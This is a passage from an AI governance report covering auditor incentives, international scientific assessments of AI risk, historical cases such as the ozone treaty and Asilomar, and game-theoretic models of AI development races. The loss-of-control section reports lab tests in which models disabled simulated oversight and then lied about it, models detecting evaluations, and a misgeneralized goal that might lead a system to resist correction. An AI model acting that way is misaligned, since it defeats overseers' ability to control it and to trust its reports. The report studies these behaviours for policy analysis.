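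About half of the plants, selected at random, moved to a new system, while the rest kept the old one. The new system assigned each plant an auditor at random instead of letting the plant choose, and paid each auditor a fixed fee from a central pool. Other technicians repeated the measurements at some of these plants. In the second year, auditors also earned more if their readings were accurate.

Under the old system, auditors reported that only 7% of plants exceeded the limit for airborne particles. Independent measurements put the true share at 59%. Many of the auditors' readings fell just below the limit. Auditors in the new system were about 80% less likely to falsely report that a reading met the standard.

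Average emissions were also 0.21 standard deviations lower at plants in the new system than at the others, or about a fifth of the typical spread between plants. The reductions came mainly from the worst polluters, which had the most to lose from honest reports. Because most of the reforms were introduced together, the experiment cannot separate the effects of random assignment, central payment and repeated measurements.

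The conflict of interest is much the same in AI, and a government could copy the remedy. New York will charge large developers a share of the cost of running its programme. A government could use a similar levy to pay auditors and assign them to companies, and an AI security institute could repeat a sample of their tests. Developers would object to sharing secrets with auditors they didn't choose, but the government could vet the auditors first and bar them from working for competitors.

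Other parts of the experiment are harder to apply to AI. The plants had to meet numerical limits, and a second technician could remeasure the same chimney. AI safeguards have no agreed numerical standard, so two honest auditors may disagree, and paying them for accuracy would require someone to decide who was right. Repeated checks would work best for narrow facts, such as whether a sandbox can reach the internet or whether staff reported an incident on time.

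There are also far fewer AI developers to audit. The EU chapter's drafters expected its obligations to apply to only 5 to 15 of them. With so few, even random assignment would not stop an auditor from being given the same company repeatedly. Qualified auditors are also scarce and may hope to work for one of the developers later. In Gujarat, accurate reports reduced pollution partly because the regulator could impose heavy penalties on plants, including closure. A $1 million fine gives a developer less reason to change its behaviour, even if the auditor is honest.

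## How experts reach consensus on AI risks and what it changes

A government learns about particular models and companies from incident reports and audits. To decide which protocols developers should follow, it also has to judge how serious the dangers are, and few governments can do that alone. The United Nations' *Preliminary Report of the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI* (2026) finds that most countries, including many advanced economies, lack the expertise to assess the most capable models. An international scientific assessment is meant to help by having experts from many countries review the research and set out what they know, what is uncertain and where they disagree.

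### How three groups of experts work

The usual model is the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC). Scientists write its reports, but governments approve the summary for policymakers line by line. Governments find it hard to later dismiss a sentence they have approved, but the process is slow and gives reluctant governments a chance to weaken the wording. None of the three main expert groups on advanced AI gives governments this power of approval.

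Yoshua Bengio chairs the first group, which writes the *International AI Safety Report*. Governments requested the report at the 2023 AI summit at Bletchley Park in the UK. An advisory panel nominated by more than 30 countries and international organisations comments on the draft, as do senior researchers, civil society groups and companies such as Anthropic and OpenAI. The writers decide which comments to accept. The 2026 edition covers research published before December 2025. Where experts disagree, Bengio and colleagues describe the competing views but don't count how many hold each. The nominating countries include China but not the United States, although many researchers at American institutions took part.

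The second group is the UN panel, which the General Assembly created in August 2025. According to the United Nations, more than 2,600 people applied. The Secretary-General proposed 40 of them, with no more than two of any nationality. Members must disclose conflicts of interest, and the UN does not review or approve their findings.

Governments voted on who would write those findings. The United Nations' *General Assembly Appoints Artificial Intelligence Panel, Names Joint Inspection Unit Members* records a vote of 117 to 2, with the United States and Paraguay against. The American delegate called the panel an overreach of the UN's mandate. Ukraine abstained because of a possible conflict of interest involving Russia's nominee. The UK asked the panel to publish its procedures for handling disagreements. In its preliminary report of July 2026, the panel claims "a broad consensus" but adds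 that no member has to endorse every point, so readers cannot tell which members dispute which findings. A comprehensive report will follow in 2027 (United Nations, 2026).

The third group, the International Dialogues on AI Safety (IDAIS), is less formal. Tsinghua University's *Tsinghua experts and global AI leaders sign the IDAIS London Declaration* reports that Bengio, Andrew Yao, Ya-Qin Zhang and Stuart Russell founded it in 2023 and lists five meetings since, the latest in London in 2026. Participants sign a joint statement rather than systematically reviewing the evidence, and a scientist who disagrees can decline to sign. But their statements recommend policies, which the other two groups avoid.

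Agreement among the three groups is weaker confirmation than it looks, because Bengio chairs the *International AI Safety Report*, co-chairs the UN panel and helped found IDAIS. Zhang signed the first three IDAIS statements, according to *International Dialogues on AI Safety*, and is a senior adviser to the *International AI Safety Report*, as are Yao and Russell. The UN panel is the best evidence of wider agreement, since most of its members were selected separately and hold no such post in the other groups.

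### What the assessments agree on

The *International AI Safety Report* and the United Nations panel both find that AI capabilities are improving faster than people's ability to test and govern them, and that models increasingly detect when they are being tested. The UN panel adds that developers lack reliable ways to keep control of highly autonomous systems.

Experts are most confident about harms that have already occurred. Bengio and colleagues consider the evidence robust for some risks, such as harm from AI-generated media. They are less sure about biological weapons, because nobody knows how much practical obstacles still hold people back. For risks that depend on future capabilities, the evidence comes mainly from laboratory studies, modelling and theory.

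Experts' confidence is harder to compare in AI risk assessments than in climate science. When the IPCC calls something "very likely", it means a probability of at least 90%. Words such as "plausible" in the AI assessments have no fixed probability, so two experts could approve the same sentence while one has 5% in mind and the other 50%.

A panel's findings are also distinct from its leaders' opinions. The UN panel found in its summary that weak risk management may lead to catastrophic outcomes. In the UN press release, the panel's co-chair Maria Ressa went further, calling the risks to societies, security and humanity "too high".

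### How likely loss of control is

Bengio and colleagues define loss of control as a situation in which AI systems operate outside anyone's control and regaining control is extremely costly or impossible. The July 2026 attack on Hugging Face does not meet this definition, because OpenAI found and stopped the agents within weeks. Some experts think loss of control could end in human extinction. Others consider this implausible because they think AI will never have the necessary abilities or that monitoring will catch dangerous behaviour in time.

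People would lose control of an AI system only if the system could undermine human control, it tended to use that ability, and people deployed it where it had the opportunity.

Evidence is mixed on whether AI systems are able to cause loss of control. In laboratory tests, models told to pursue a goal "at all costs" switched off simulated oversight and then made false statements about what they had done. Such models usually fail in basic ways, or researchers catch them. In February 2026, Bengio and colleagues judged that agents could not yet work alone for long enough to cause loss of control. That judgement quickly became dated. The United Nations panel cites a finding that the length of software tasks agents can complete doubles every four to seven months, and OpenAI's agents cooperated for days in July.

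The dispute over tendency is about what models learn in training. In one experiment, researchers trained an agent to collect a coin that was always in the same place. When they moved the coin, the agent ignored it and went to the old location. It had learned a goal that fitted its training but was not the one the researchers intended. A far more capable system with a wrong goal might resist correction, but this experiment cannot show how often that would happen.

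A model's opportunity to cause harm depends on the access people give it. A model that can run code on a power company's network can do more damage than one that only answers questions.

Modest disagreement about each condition can produce a large disagreement overall, because the probabilities multiply. Suppose that one expert puts the chance of sufficient ability at 80%, the chance of a harmful tendency given that ability at 50%, and the chance of an opportunity given both at 50%. Another expert's estimates are 40%, 10% and 25%:

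0.80 × 0.50 × 0.50 = 20%

0.40 × 0.10 × 0.25 = 1%

The second expert may find the first expert's conclusion absurd, even though their estimates of ability and opportunity differ only by a factor of two. Better evidence about tendency would reduce their disagreement the most.

Survey estimates of AI risk are not very dependable. Katja Grace and colleagues surveyed 2,778 AI researchers in 2023 for *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*. The median respondent saw a 5% chance that AI would cause human extinction or similarly permanent disempowerment. Other respondents, chosen at random, were asked only about that outcome resulting from people's inability to control AI, and their median was 10%. The second possibility is part of the first and cannot be more likely, so the wording of the question probably affected the answers as much as any real belief did.

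### How soon it could happen

Forecasters in 2026 disagree by about two decades on when AI will be capable enough for loss of control to be a practical concern. The superforecasters in the table are people with strong records in forecasting competitions.

| Forecaster | Event | Forecast |
|---|---|---|
| Jack Clark, co-founder of Anthropic | AI builds its own successor without human involvement | About 60% by the end of 2028 |
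| Users of the forecasting site Metaculus | First general AI system | October 2032 |
| Superforecasters surveyed by the Forecasting Research Institute | Artificial general intelligence | Median 2047, if it arrives before 2100 |
| Experts surveyed by the same institute | Artificial general intelligence | Median 2050, if it arrives before 2100 |

The forecasts differ partly because they define the event differently. The institute's survey uses a demanding standard, requiring AI to outperform a professional at the 90th percentile in every mainly non-physical occupation. Clark's forecast concerns only AI development, which his employer is trying to automate. The institute concluded from recent test results that its median expert was substantially underestimating progress.

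None of these forecasts predicts loss of control. A very capable system may stay under control, and a less capable one could do serious damage if its developer gives it too much access. The dates matter mainly because they determine how long governments have to prepare. If Clark is right, governments have about two years to agree on rules, which is less time than some treaties take to enter into force.

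### Agreeing on the danger but not the remedy

People can agree that a danger exists but disagree about its size, or agree on its size but want different remedies. For example, LeCun and the scientists behind the October 2026 letter both blame poor containment for that year's incidents but disagree about how much danger the incidents reveal.

The IDAIS participants have gone furthest towards agreeing on remedies. In Beijing in 2024, they proposed red lines against developing AI that can copy or improve itself autonomously, seek power or deceive its creators. Their statement from Venice later that year, excerpted in Noema's *AI Safety Is A Global Public Good*, proposes that developers demonstrate to national authorities that a system will not cross such lines. States could make market access depend on compliance with global standards. IDAIS's *Consensus Statement on AI Safety as a Global Public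 Good* (2024) also calls for independent audits and research into how to verify safety claims.

According to IDAIS's *Bringing together senior scientists from around the world*, the next meeting, in July 2025, dealt with misalignment, meaning AI that pursues goals its developers did not intend. Participants again called for red lines, as well as research into systems that are safe by design. Scientists attend these meetings because they already take extreme risks seriously, so their agreement is weak evidence of what the rest of the field would accept.

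Governments may accept what experts say about a danger and still give another goal priority. Before the UN's first Global Dialogue on AI Governance in Geneva in July 2026, the organisers received more than 1,500 written submissions. Brookings' *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* reports that most groups ranked safety first, while governments alone ranked capacity-building first. A country with few engineers and little computing power may reasonably worry more about missing the benefits of AI than about losing control of models it cannot build.

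People can also use the same terms for different concerns. DigiChina's *Forum* identifies a speech at the World AI Conference as President Xi Jinping's first known mention of loss-of-control risks specific to AI, but doubts that he meant what AI safety researchers mean by loss of control. A Communist Party journal had just used a wider idea of human control that includes preserving people's own judgement and power. A protocol for testing whether models resist shutdown would address the researchers' concern but only part of this wider one.

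### Haas's theory of epistemic communities

Peter Haas, an American political scientist, argued in the journal *International Organization* in 1992 that governments often haven't decided what they want on technical problems. They ask experts because they don't understand the problem well enough to know which policy would serve them. Experts have little effect if governments have already decided.

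Haas called a group of recognised experts an epistemic community if they share values, beliefs about what causes the problem, standards for judging evidence, and a policy goal. Members use their causal beliefs to explain to officials what the country stands to lose, which changes how officials see the national interest. Members then move into ministries and international bodies, where they keep their influence after the first decision.

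The theory can be tested by looking at when governments change position. If Haas is right, they should do so after the experts gain access to them, and the governments with the closest links to the experts should change first. If interests alone explain policy, the change should come when action becomes cheap or profitable, whatever the experts believe.

AI researchers only partly fit the definition, because the IDAIS participants share causal beliefs and a policy goal but the wider field does not. Some researchers do have access to policymakers. Concordia AI's *Special Edition* reports that Zheng Nanning, who had briefed the Chinese Communist Party's Politburo on AI, warned in 2025 of losing control of self-improving AI. Geoffrey Hinton discussed safety privately with Chinese officials at about the same time. Xi's speech came later, as Haas would predict, but the timing alone does not establish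 that these scientists influenced it.

### Ozone from suspicion to phase-out

Haas tested his theory on the ozone layer, which shields the Earth from ultraviolet radiation. In 1974, the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland proposed that chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), used in refrigerators and spray cans, release chlorine high in the atmosphere, where it destroys ozone.

Scientists soon took the mechanism seriously, but their estimates of its effect kept changing. The US National Academy of Sciences put the eventual loss of ozone at about 7% in 1976, 16.5% in 1979, 5–9% in 1982 and 2–4% in 1984. Governments adopted rules in stages while the science developed:

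| Date | State of the science | What governments adopted |
|---|---|---|
| March 1985 | Plausible mechanism, with unstable estimates of the loss | Vienna Convention: research and cooperation, no cuts |
| September 1987 | Models predicting future loss; a hole over Antarctica with an unsettled cause | Montreal Protocol: halve CFC use by 1998 |
| 1990 and 1992 | CFCs identified as the cause of the hole; losses measured elsewhere | Amendments and adjustments: end CFC use by 2000, then by 1996 in richer countries |

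A British team reported the Antarctic ozone hole in May 1985, two months after governments had adopted the Vienna Convention. Springtime ozone over the team's station had fallen by more than a third, which no model had predicted. In 1986, an assessment by about 150 scientists estimated that CFC emissions at the 1980 rate would eventually destroy about 9% of the world's ozone. The assessment became the common scientific basis for the negotiations.

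Richard Benedick, the chief American negotiator of the Montreal Protocol, recalls in *Ozone Diplomacy* (1991) that delegates did not discuss the Antarctic ozone hole, because its cause was still in dispute. Researchers flying through the hole did not announce strong evidence that chlorine from CFCs was causing it until about two weeks after the protocol was signed. The first binding cuts therefore required agreement only that CFCs would probably cause serious damage, and the complete phase-out came after there was proof that they already had.

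The protocol also required expert panels to reassess the science, the environmental effects and the available technology at least every four years, so governments could start with a moderate cut and deepen it later.

### Other explanations for the Montreal Protocol

Haas found that atmospheric scientists and their allies were present in the US environment agency, the State Department and the UN Environment Programme. The United States, where they had good access, pushed for cuts in CFCs, while the European Community, where they had less, resisted. This fits his theory, but the two sides also had different commercial interests. The United States had banned most CFC spray cans in 1978, whereas European companies still had a large market for them and exported CFCs.

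James Maxwell and Forrest Briscoe give industry a larger role in *There's Money in the Air* (1997). DuPont, the largest CFC producer, expected to profit from substitutes if regulation created a market for them. American producers also preferred an international limit to a national one that their foreign competitors would escape. This helps explain why they dropped their opposition in 1986, before the cause of the ozone hole was known. But DuPont did not promise to stop making CFCs until March 1988, days after a scientific panel reported that ozone was declining over the northern hemisphere too.

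Another explanation is that a powerful state acted in its own interest. In *Of Montreal and Kyoto* (2007), the legal scholar Cass Sunstein cites official estimates that the protocol would bring the United States benefits of about $3.6 trillion, mainly from fewer skin cancers, at a cost of $21 billion. Even if no other country had cut CFCs, doing so would have brought the United States about $1.4 trillion in benefits. A government that believed these figures needed no persuasion to act, but it could not have calculated them without scientists' estimates of ozone loss and its effect on health, which is the influence Haas describes.

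Karen Litfin's *Ozone Discourses* (1994) stresses public alarm and how people presented the science. She argues that the ozone hole made precaution persuasive even though negotiators formally set the hole aside. She also finds that atmospheric scientists did not agree on policy, and that officials who understood the science turned it into arguments for cuts in ozone-depleting chemicals.

Science was necessary because CFCs are harmless at ground level, and nobody would otherwise have suspected them. But science alone was not enough, and the basic theory had not led to any international cuts by early 1985. American pressure and the prospect of substitutes made the 1987 cuts possible, and stronger evidence then made it much harder to argue against deeper ones.

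### Asilomar and the rules for recombinant DNA

In the 1970s, biologists adopted rules with far less evidence. They had learned to combine DNA from different organisms and feared that a modified bacterium might spread disease. In July 1974, Paul Berg and ten colleagues asked scientists around the world to postpone certain experiments. About 140 people, mostly biologists, met at Asilomar in California in February 1975 to decide how the work could resume.

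No accident had happened, and the participants disagreed widely about how likely one was, but they agreed to match containment to the estimated danger. The safest experiments would need only ordinary precautions, and riskier ones would need special laboratories and weakened bacteria that could not survive outside them. They would postpone the most dangerous experiments.

The US National Institutes of Health turned these principles into detailed guidelines in June 1976. Laboratories that broke them could lose their federal funding, and other countries introduced similar rules. From 1978, the agency relaxed its guidelines as experience and experiments suggested that most of the work was safer than biologists had feared. The original agreement therefore concerned a possible danger and a temporary precaution, and did not require biologists to settle how large the risk was.

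In *Molecular Politics* (1994), the historian Susan Wright argues that biologists treated the danger as a technical matter of laboratory containment partly to keep control of their field and avoid legislation. The meeting left biological weapons off its agenda. The public was also alarmed, and in July 1976 the city council of Cambridge, Massachusetts, halted the riskier experiments at its universities for several months. The threat of stricter local laws gave laboratories a good reason to comply with the guidelines, though the halt came too late to explain why scientists wrote them.

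### How much agreement AI protocols would need

How much experts need to agree depends on how burdensome the remedy is and whether governments can reverse it. Like the Asilomar rules, running cyber evaluations behind an air gap slows some research but stops little of it, and developers could relax the restriction if it proved unnecessary. An expert who puts the chance of catastrophe at 1% and one who puts it at 20% could both support it.

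A red line that halts AI development is closer to banning CFCs before anyone has a substitute. A company would give up its most valuable product, and a government might fear falling behind a rival. An expert who puts the risk at 1% could reasonably refuse to support a halt, so agreement that the danger exists would not be enough. Governments would probably need either much stronger evidence of how large the risk is or a safer kind of AI that can do most of the same work.

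AI also lacks some of the conditions that helped in the earlier cases. Most of the American researchers at Asilomar depended on public funding, so one agency could enforce the rules, but private companies pay for most frontier AI. Atmospheric scientists could measure ozone independently of DuPont, whereas outside experts depend on AI developers for access to the models they study.

The Montreal Protocol's four-year reviews would be too slow for AI. If the task lengths cited by the UN panel kept doubling every four to seven months, they would grow about 100-fold to 4,000-fold between reviews. The panel plans to update its preliminary findings during the year and to issue short briefs between its main reports. An AI protocol would need a similar way to change its technical requirements without waiting for governments to renegotiate the whole agreement.

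## How competition discourages precautions and what could offset it

A developer can fully agree with experts about a danger and still skip precautions for fear of losing to a rival that skips them. Testing takes time, safeguards turn some customers away, and an air gap slows research. Whether developers keep following a shared protocol under this pressure depends on how much they gain by ignoring it. Game theory, the mathematical study of decisions whose results depend on what others decide, can be used to analyze this.

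### A race between two developers

In an illustrative game with invented numbers, two developers compete for a prize worth 100, and each chooses to be careful or careless. If they make the same choice, each has a 50% chance of winning. If only one is careless, it has an 80% chance, because precautions slow the other down. The winner's model then has a 1% chance of causing an accident if the winner was careful and a 10% chance if the winner was careless. If there is an accident, each developer loses 100, perhaps because governments shut down the whole industry.

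If both developers are careful, each expects 50 from the prize minus 1 for the risk of an accident, or 49. If both are careless, each expects 50 − 10 = 40. If only one is careless, the chance of an accident is 0.8 × 10% + 0.2 × 1% = 8.2%, so the careless developer expects 80 − 8.2 = 71.8 and the careful one expects 20 − 8.2 = 11.8.

| A developer's expected payoff | Rival is careful | Rival is careless |
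|---|---|---|
| Developer is careful | 49 | 11.8 |
| Developer is careless | 71.8 | 40 |

Each developer does better by being careless, whatever its rival does. If the rival is careful, a careless developer gets 71.8 instead of 49, and if the rival is careless, it gets 40 instead of 11.8. Both developers therefore end up with 40, although both would have got 49 by being careful. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma. Promising to be careful doesn't solve it, because each developer still does better by breaking the promise.

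A penalty can remove the incentive to skip precautions. If the expected penalty, which is the fine multiplied by the chance of getting caught, exceeds 22.8 (71.8 minus 49), neither developer gains by cheating on a careful rival. If it exceeds 28.2 (40 minus 11.8), each developer does best by taking care, whatever the other does. If inspectors caught half of all cheats, the fine would have to be about 46 to sustain mutual care. That is $4.6 billion for a prize of $10 billion, while California's maximum fine is $1 million per violation.

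Detecting cheating early also discourages it. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) models an agreement between two states and notes that rapid detection could reduce the first defector's chance of winning to about 50%. In the game above, the careless developer no longer gains by cheating once its chance of winning falls from 80% to about 55%.

### When both developers fear the accident

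If both developers come to believe that each would lose 500 in an accident, mutual care now yields 50 − 5 = 45, while carelessness against a careful rival yields only 80 − 41 = 39. Against a careless rival, carelessness is still better, because it yields 0 while care yields −21.

The developers now face an assurance problem, in which each wants to be careful if the other is, and the remaining obstacle is doubt about whether the other will be. With these payoffs, a developer should be careful only if it is at least 78% sure that its rival will be. A shared protocol can provide that confidence without penalties, but only if both developers trust it. The game remains a prisoner's dilemma until each developer would lose about 417 from an accident. Above about 1,667, being careful is best even if the rival is careless.

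*Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) reaches a similar result for two states that can either race towards superintelligence or pause. As the states come to believe that losing control would be more harmful, they can reach a point where each would pause if it trusted the other to do the same. If they believe the harm would be greater still, both pause out of self-interest. A smaller advantage for the winner also makes a pause easier to sustain. When the states are not equally strong, the leader may pause while the state behind it sees a chance to overtake and races alone. The preprint has not been peer reviewed, and two of its seven authors are affiliated with the Future of Life Institute, which has called for a prohibition on superintelligence.

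*Against racing to AGI* (2025) also rejects the prisoner's dilemma as a description of AI competition. It argues that people may overestimate the gains from winning and that racing makes opponents more likely to race.

One experiment gives some reason to doubt that fear of an accident is enough to make developers take precautions. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, Fernández Domingos and Han (2026) had pairs of people choose repeatedly between safe and unsafe development. An unsafe choice moved a player forward 1.5 steps instead of one and paid more immediately. It also raised the chance that the player would suffer a setback after winning or tying, up to 10%, 60% or 90%.

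The researchers had predicted that players would be more careful when the maximum was 90% than when it was 60%, but they found no significant difference. The rival's last move mattered more. When the players were level and a participant had just played safe, an unsafe move by the rival multiplied the participant's odds of playing unsafe next by about 1.8. Players who had fallen behind also tended to take more risks, though this result was statistically significant in only one of the two fullest analyses.

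Fernández Domingos and Han looked for these patterns after their predictions had failed, so the patterns need confirmation. The setback also hurt only the player who had taken the risk, whereas the assurance argument concerns an accident that hurts both sides. Still, the results suggest that a developer may respond more to what it sees its rival do than to a higher estimate of the danger.

### How information about rivals can raise the danger

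In the best-known published model of an AI race, *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013), each team chooses a safety level from 0 to 1. A team's score is its capability minus its safety level, and the highest score wins. If the winner chose a safety level of 0.7, its AI has a 70% chance of succeeding and a 30% chance of causing a disaster.

A team values its own success at 1 and a disaster at 0. If a rival succeeds, the team gets 1 minus its "enmity". At an enmity of 1, a rival's victory is as bad as a disaster, and at 0 the team doesn't mind who wins. Chance determines each team's capability, which lies between 0 and a maximum, μ. When μ is high, capability affects a team's chance of winning more than skipping precautions does.

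The table gives the risk of disaster for four cases, calculated from the formulas in *Racing to the Precipice*.

| Teams | Enmity | μ | Nobody knows any team's capability | Each team knows only its own | Everyone knows every team's |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 2 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| 2 | 0.5 | 2 | 0% | 19% | 23% |
| 5 | 1 | 2 | 60% | 67% | 67% |
| 2 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 50% | 78% | 67% |

Less enmity between teams reduces the risk of disaster and, in most situations, more teams increase it. Surprisingly, knowing more about capabilities can also make a disaster more likely. When everyone knows every team's capability, the leading team chooses a safety level equal to its lead divided by its enmity, up to a maximum of 1. At an enmity of 1, a team that is 1 ahead chooses complete safety, but a team that is only 0.3 ahead chooses a level of 0.3 and runs a 70% risk of disaster. Teams that don't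 know how close the race is have less reason to reduce precautions.

The danger does not always rise as teams learn more. In the last row, where enmity is low and skill matters little, the risk is highest when teams know only their own capability, lower when they know every team's, and lowest when they know none.

This finding matters for protocols that require developers to publish test results, because a rival can learn from a high score that it is falling behind. But the finding is about knowledge of capability, whereas in the assurance game a developer needs to know whether its rival is taking precautions. An independent evaluator could confirm that a rival's safeguards are in place without revealing how capable its unreleased model is.

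Both models leave out harm to anyone but the developers. In the first game, a developer considers only its own loss of 100, even if the public's loss is thousands of times larger, so a solution that satisfies both developers could still be far too risky for society. The models also assume that developers choose to be careless, but OpenAI's staff let a cyber evaluation continue in June 2026 because they misjudged an alert.

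Each model also describes a single race with one winner, whereas real developers compete over one AI system after another. In the first game, a developer that cheats gains 22.8 once. If its rival then stops being careful too, the cheater gets 40 instead of 49 in each later contest, and after three of them it has lost more than it gained. Repeated competition can therefore sustain care without an outside penalty, provided that developers notice cheating and none expects to win permanently. Neither calculation includes the higher price that customers may pay for a reliable system.

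### Market access tied to certification

Robert Trager and colleagues proposed in *International Governance of Civilian AI* (2023) that an international organisation certify countries instead of companies. The organisation would check whether a country's regulation of AI developers met an agreed standard. Certified countries could then refuse to import products made with AI from uncertified countries, and refuse to sell them specialised chips. Shipping already has a similar system, in which ports inspect foreign ships and can detain substandard ones.

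Certification changes the incentives for governments as well as developers. A government that tolerates careless developers would put its other exporters at risk, so those exporters would have a reason to press for better regulation.

The expected loss from carelessness depends on how much of the prize comes from certified countries' markets. In the two-developer game, suppose that these countries always detect carelessness and close their markets to a careless winner. The careless developer wins 80% of the time, so those markets would have to make up at least 28.5% of the prize for its expected loss to reach 22.8. If the countries detected only half of the cases, the share would have to be at least 57%.

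A certified country also has to recognise the products it wants to exclude. This is harder than inspecting a ship, because a program written with the help of an uncertified model may look like any other. Excluding a model also hurts the importing country if that model is the best available, and small countries may be unwilling to anger a government whose technology they need. A country could also pass a good law to obtain its certificate and then neglect to enforce it. Like a national ban, exclusion protects a hospital from a foreign attacker only if it persuades the developer's government to require precautions.

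Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, favours a related approach in his June 2026 essay *Policy on the AI Exponential*. Democracies would form a coalition with compatible safety rules, share chips and the benefits of AI among themselves, and deny chips and chipmaking equipment to adversaries. Other countries could join once they met the coalition's standards.

Those standards include rejecting AI-powered repression as well as following safety rules, so a government could accept every precaution and still not qualify. The Chinese newspaper Global Times called Amodei's later plan an attempt to hold China back through "technological barriers and regulatory monopolies", as quoted in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* (Alberto, 2026).

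Chip controls could raise or lower safety under the formula of Armstrong and colleagues. Suppose they widen the leader's advantage from 0.4 to 0.6. If enmity stayed at 0.5, the leader could raise its safety level from 0.8 to the maximum. But if the controls also raised enmity to 0.9, its safety level would fall to 0.67.

### A treaty triggered by computing power

*International Agreements on AI Safety* proposes a treaty that would apply only to models trained with more than a set amount of computing power. Auditors would examine each of these models and its developer's information security and risk management. An international network of AI safety institutes would oversee the audits and could pause development if the risks were unacceptable. The treaty would offer developers both of the solutions in the game by putting a careless developer's head start at risk and assuring careful developers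 that their rivals faced the same audits.

Computing power is a convenient trigger because large training runs need specialised chips from a few suppliers, and more computing power tends to produce a more capable model. But proposals for international agreements put the threshold from 10²¹ to 10²⁵ operations, a ten-thousandfold range. Trager and colleagues suggested 10²⁴. A lower threshold reduces the risk of missing dangerous models but brings in many small developers.

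Better algorithms also make any fixed threshold outdated. Suppose they cut the computing power needed for a given level of ability to a third each year. A model that takes 3 × 10²⁵ operations today would take about 3 × 10²⁴ in two years and fall below a threshold of 10²⁵. Some researchers want revisions as often as every couple of months, which is very fast for a treaty.

Once a model crosses the threshold, somebody has to judge whether its risks are acceptable. The UK institute says that evaluations cannot currently certify a system as safe. *International Agreements on AI Safety* reviews the work of the researcher Righetti, who points out that high scores don't prove danger either. He recommends designing tests whose results would persuade policymakers, such as a trial of whether non-experts could make a biological weapon. The trial with 153 novices shows how hard it is to get a clear answer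 from such a test.

A pause by one developer can also let another take the lead. *Coordinated Pausing* (Alaga and Schuett, 2023) proposes that several developers pause when one model fails its tests. The scheme has four versions: a voluntary pause under public pressure, an agreement among developers, a common auditor whose findings trigger the pause, and a legal duty. With an agreement or an auditor, a developer that reports a danger need not fall behind, because its competitors stop too. But it might then be tempted to report a doubtful result when a rival is about to release a better model.

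### Shared benefits, procurement and liability

Developers have less reason to skip precautions if the loser also gets something. In the two-developer game, the winner would have to give the loser at least 38 of the 100 to keep both developers careful, and at least 47 to make care each developer's best choice whatever the other does. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (2021) uses the model in *Racing to the Precipice* to study a related idea, a commitment to share exceptionally large profits from AI. However, developers have to agree to share before they know who will win. A company that expects to win has little reason to give up 38% of the prize, and its investors have even less reason to accept that.

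Governments can also refuse to buy from developers that don't follow a protocol. OpenAI's blueprint for a US federal framework contains such a "procurement gate". The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) objects that the gate, like the blueprint's audits and severe-risk evaluations, depends on prerequisites the blueprint does not state. Procurement also has limited influence when most customers are private. If government contracts made up 10% of the prize, losing them would reduce a careless developer's expected payoff in the game by 8, well below the 22.8 needed. A defence ministry may be reluctant to refuse the most capable model.

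Liability makes a developer pay for harm to other people, which the race models leave out, and it doesn't require anyone to specify precautions in advance. If a court made the developer that caused an accident pay damages on top of its own loss of 100, those damages would have to reach 304, more than three times the prize, to sustain mutual care in the game. A company that cannot pay that much will go bankrupt first, so the threat of damages beyond its means adds little. Victims also have to prove who caused the harm, and may have to sue in another country.

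Amodei wants regulation in addition to liability, and he doesn't think complying with a safety law should protect a company from lawsuits, according to a passage quoted in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (Mowshowitz, 2026). Mowshowitz agrees that liability is vital but not enough on its own.

### Developers' own calls to slow down

In July 2026, more than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies signed a statement, "Pacing the Frontier". It asks the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools needed to control the pace of automated AI development (MLex, *Frontier US AI employees call for 'pacing' of development*, 2026). Nolan (2026) explains in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* that the tools are for slowing development if that ever becomes necessary, so signatories don't necessarily want a slowdown now.

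The signatories want governments involved because, they say, no company can slow down alone under "intense competitive pressure". Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) describes this as a prisoner's dilemma. At least one developer, however, has described itself as being in an assurance game. According to an article in Lawfare, a publication on law and national security, the company is prepared to halt development if its competitors verifiably do the same. In a true prisoner's dilemma, it would keep going even then. But as long as nobody can verify a halt, the company can say this without having to act on it.

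In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (September 2026), Amodei went further than the employees, writing that developers must slow the rate at which models improve. He blames commercial incentives for a "race to the bottom" that makes the risks worse. His plan has three steps: embedded evaluators at each company, common standards and limits on the pace of progress among companies in democratic countries, and an attempt to coordinate with authoritarian governments. Anthropic committed to the first step without waiting for others, and the evaluators could supply the evidence that rivals need before they slow down too.

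Competition law is an obstacle to the second step because a pact between rivals to delay their products looks much like a cartel, even if its purpose is safety. Another Lawfare article suggests that the US Department of Justice and Federal Trade Commission promise, in published guidance, to weigh the benefits of good-faith safety research instead of treating such cooperation as automatically illegal.

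A limit on the pace of progress is also hard to verify. The New Indian Express opinion piece *Who gets to set AI's speed?* compares it with arms control. Satellites could count missiles, but a data centre training its own successor looks the same from outside as one answering users' questions. Evaluators inside the building could tell the difference, but rival countries would have to let them in too.

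In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026), Amodei proposes legislation that would require risk assessment, audits and embedded evaluators, and limit how fast AI can improve itself. He also says a "Race to the Top" can counteract commercial pressure. He asks new recruits to tell the companies they turned down which of Anthropic's responsible practices attracted them, and says those companies then almost always become more interested in the practice. He considers the effect very strong, but his evidence is his own experience. In the two-developer game, a reputation for responsible practices would have to be worth 22.8 to sustain mutual care.

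He concedes that the strategy works best for the leading company and that being ahead also accelerates the field. Mowshowitz thinks this is a bad tradeoff because Anthropic encourages other companies to race towards superintelligence while setting a safety standard he considers woefully inadequate.

### The objection that common rules entrench incumbents

Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, agrees with Amodei that the commercial race is dangerous but does not want the company winning it to set the pace. A limit on progress can preserve the companies' current ranking, because a company that is behind cannot catch up if everyone has to move slowly. Amodei presents part of this as an advantage when he writes that coordinated pacing would give developers time "without sacrificing commercial advantage".

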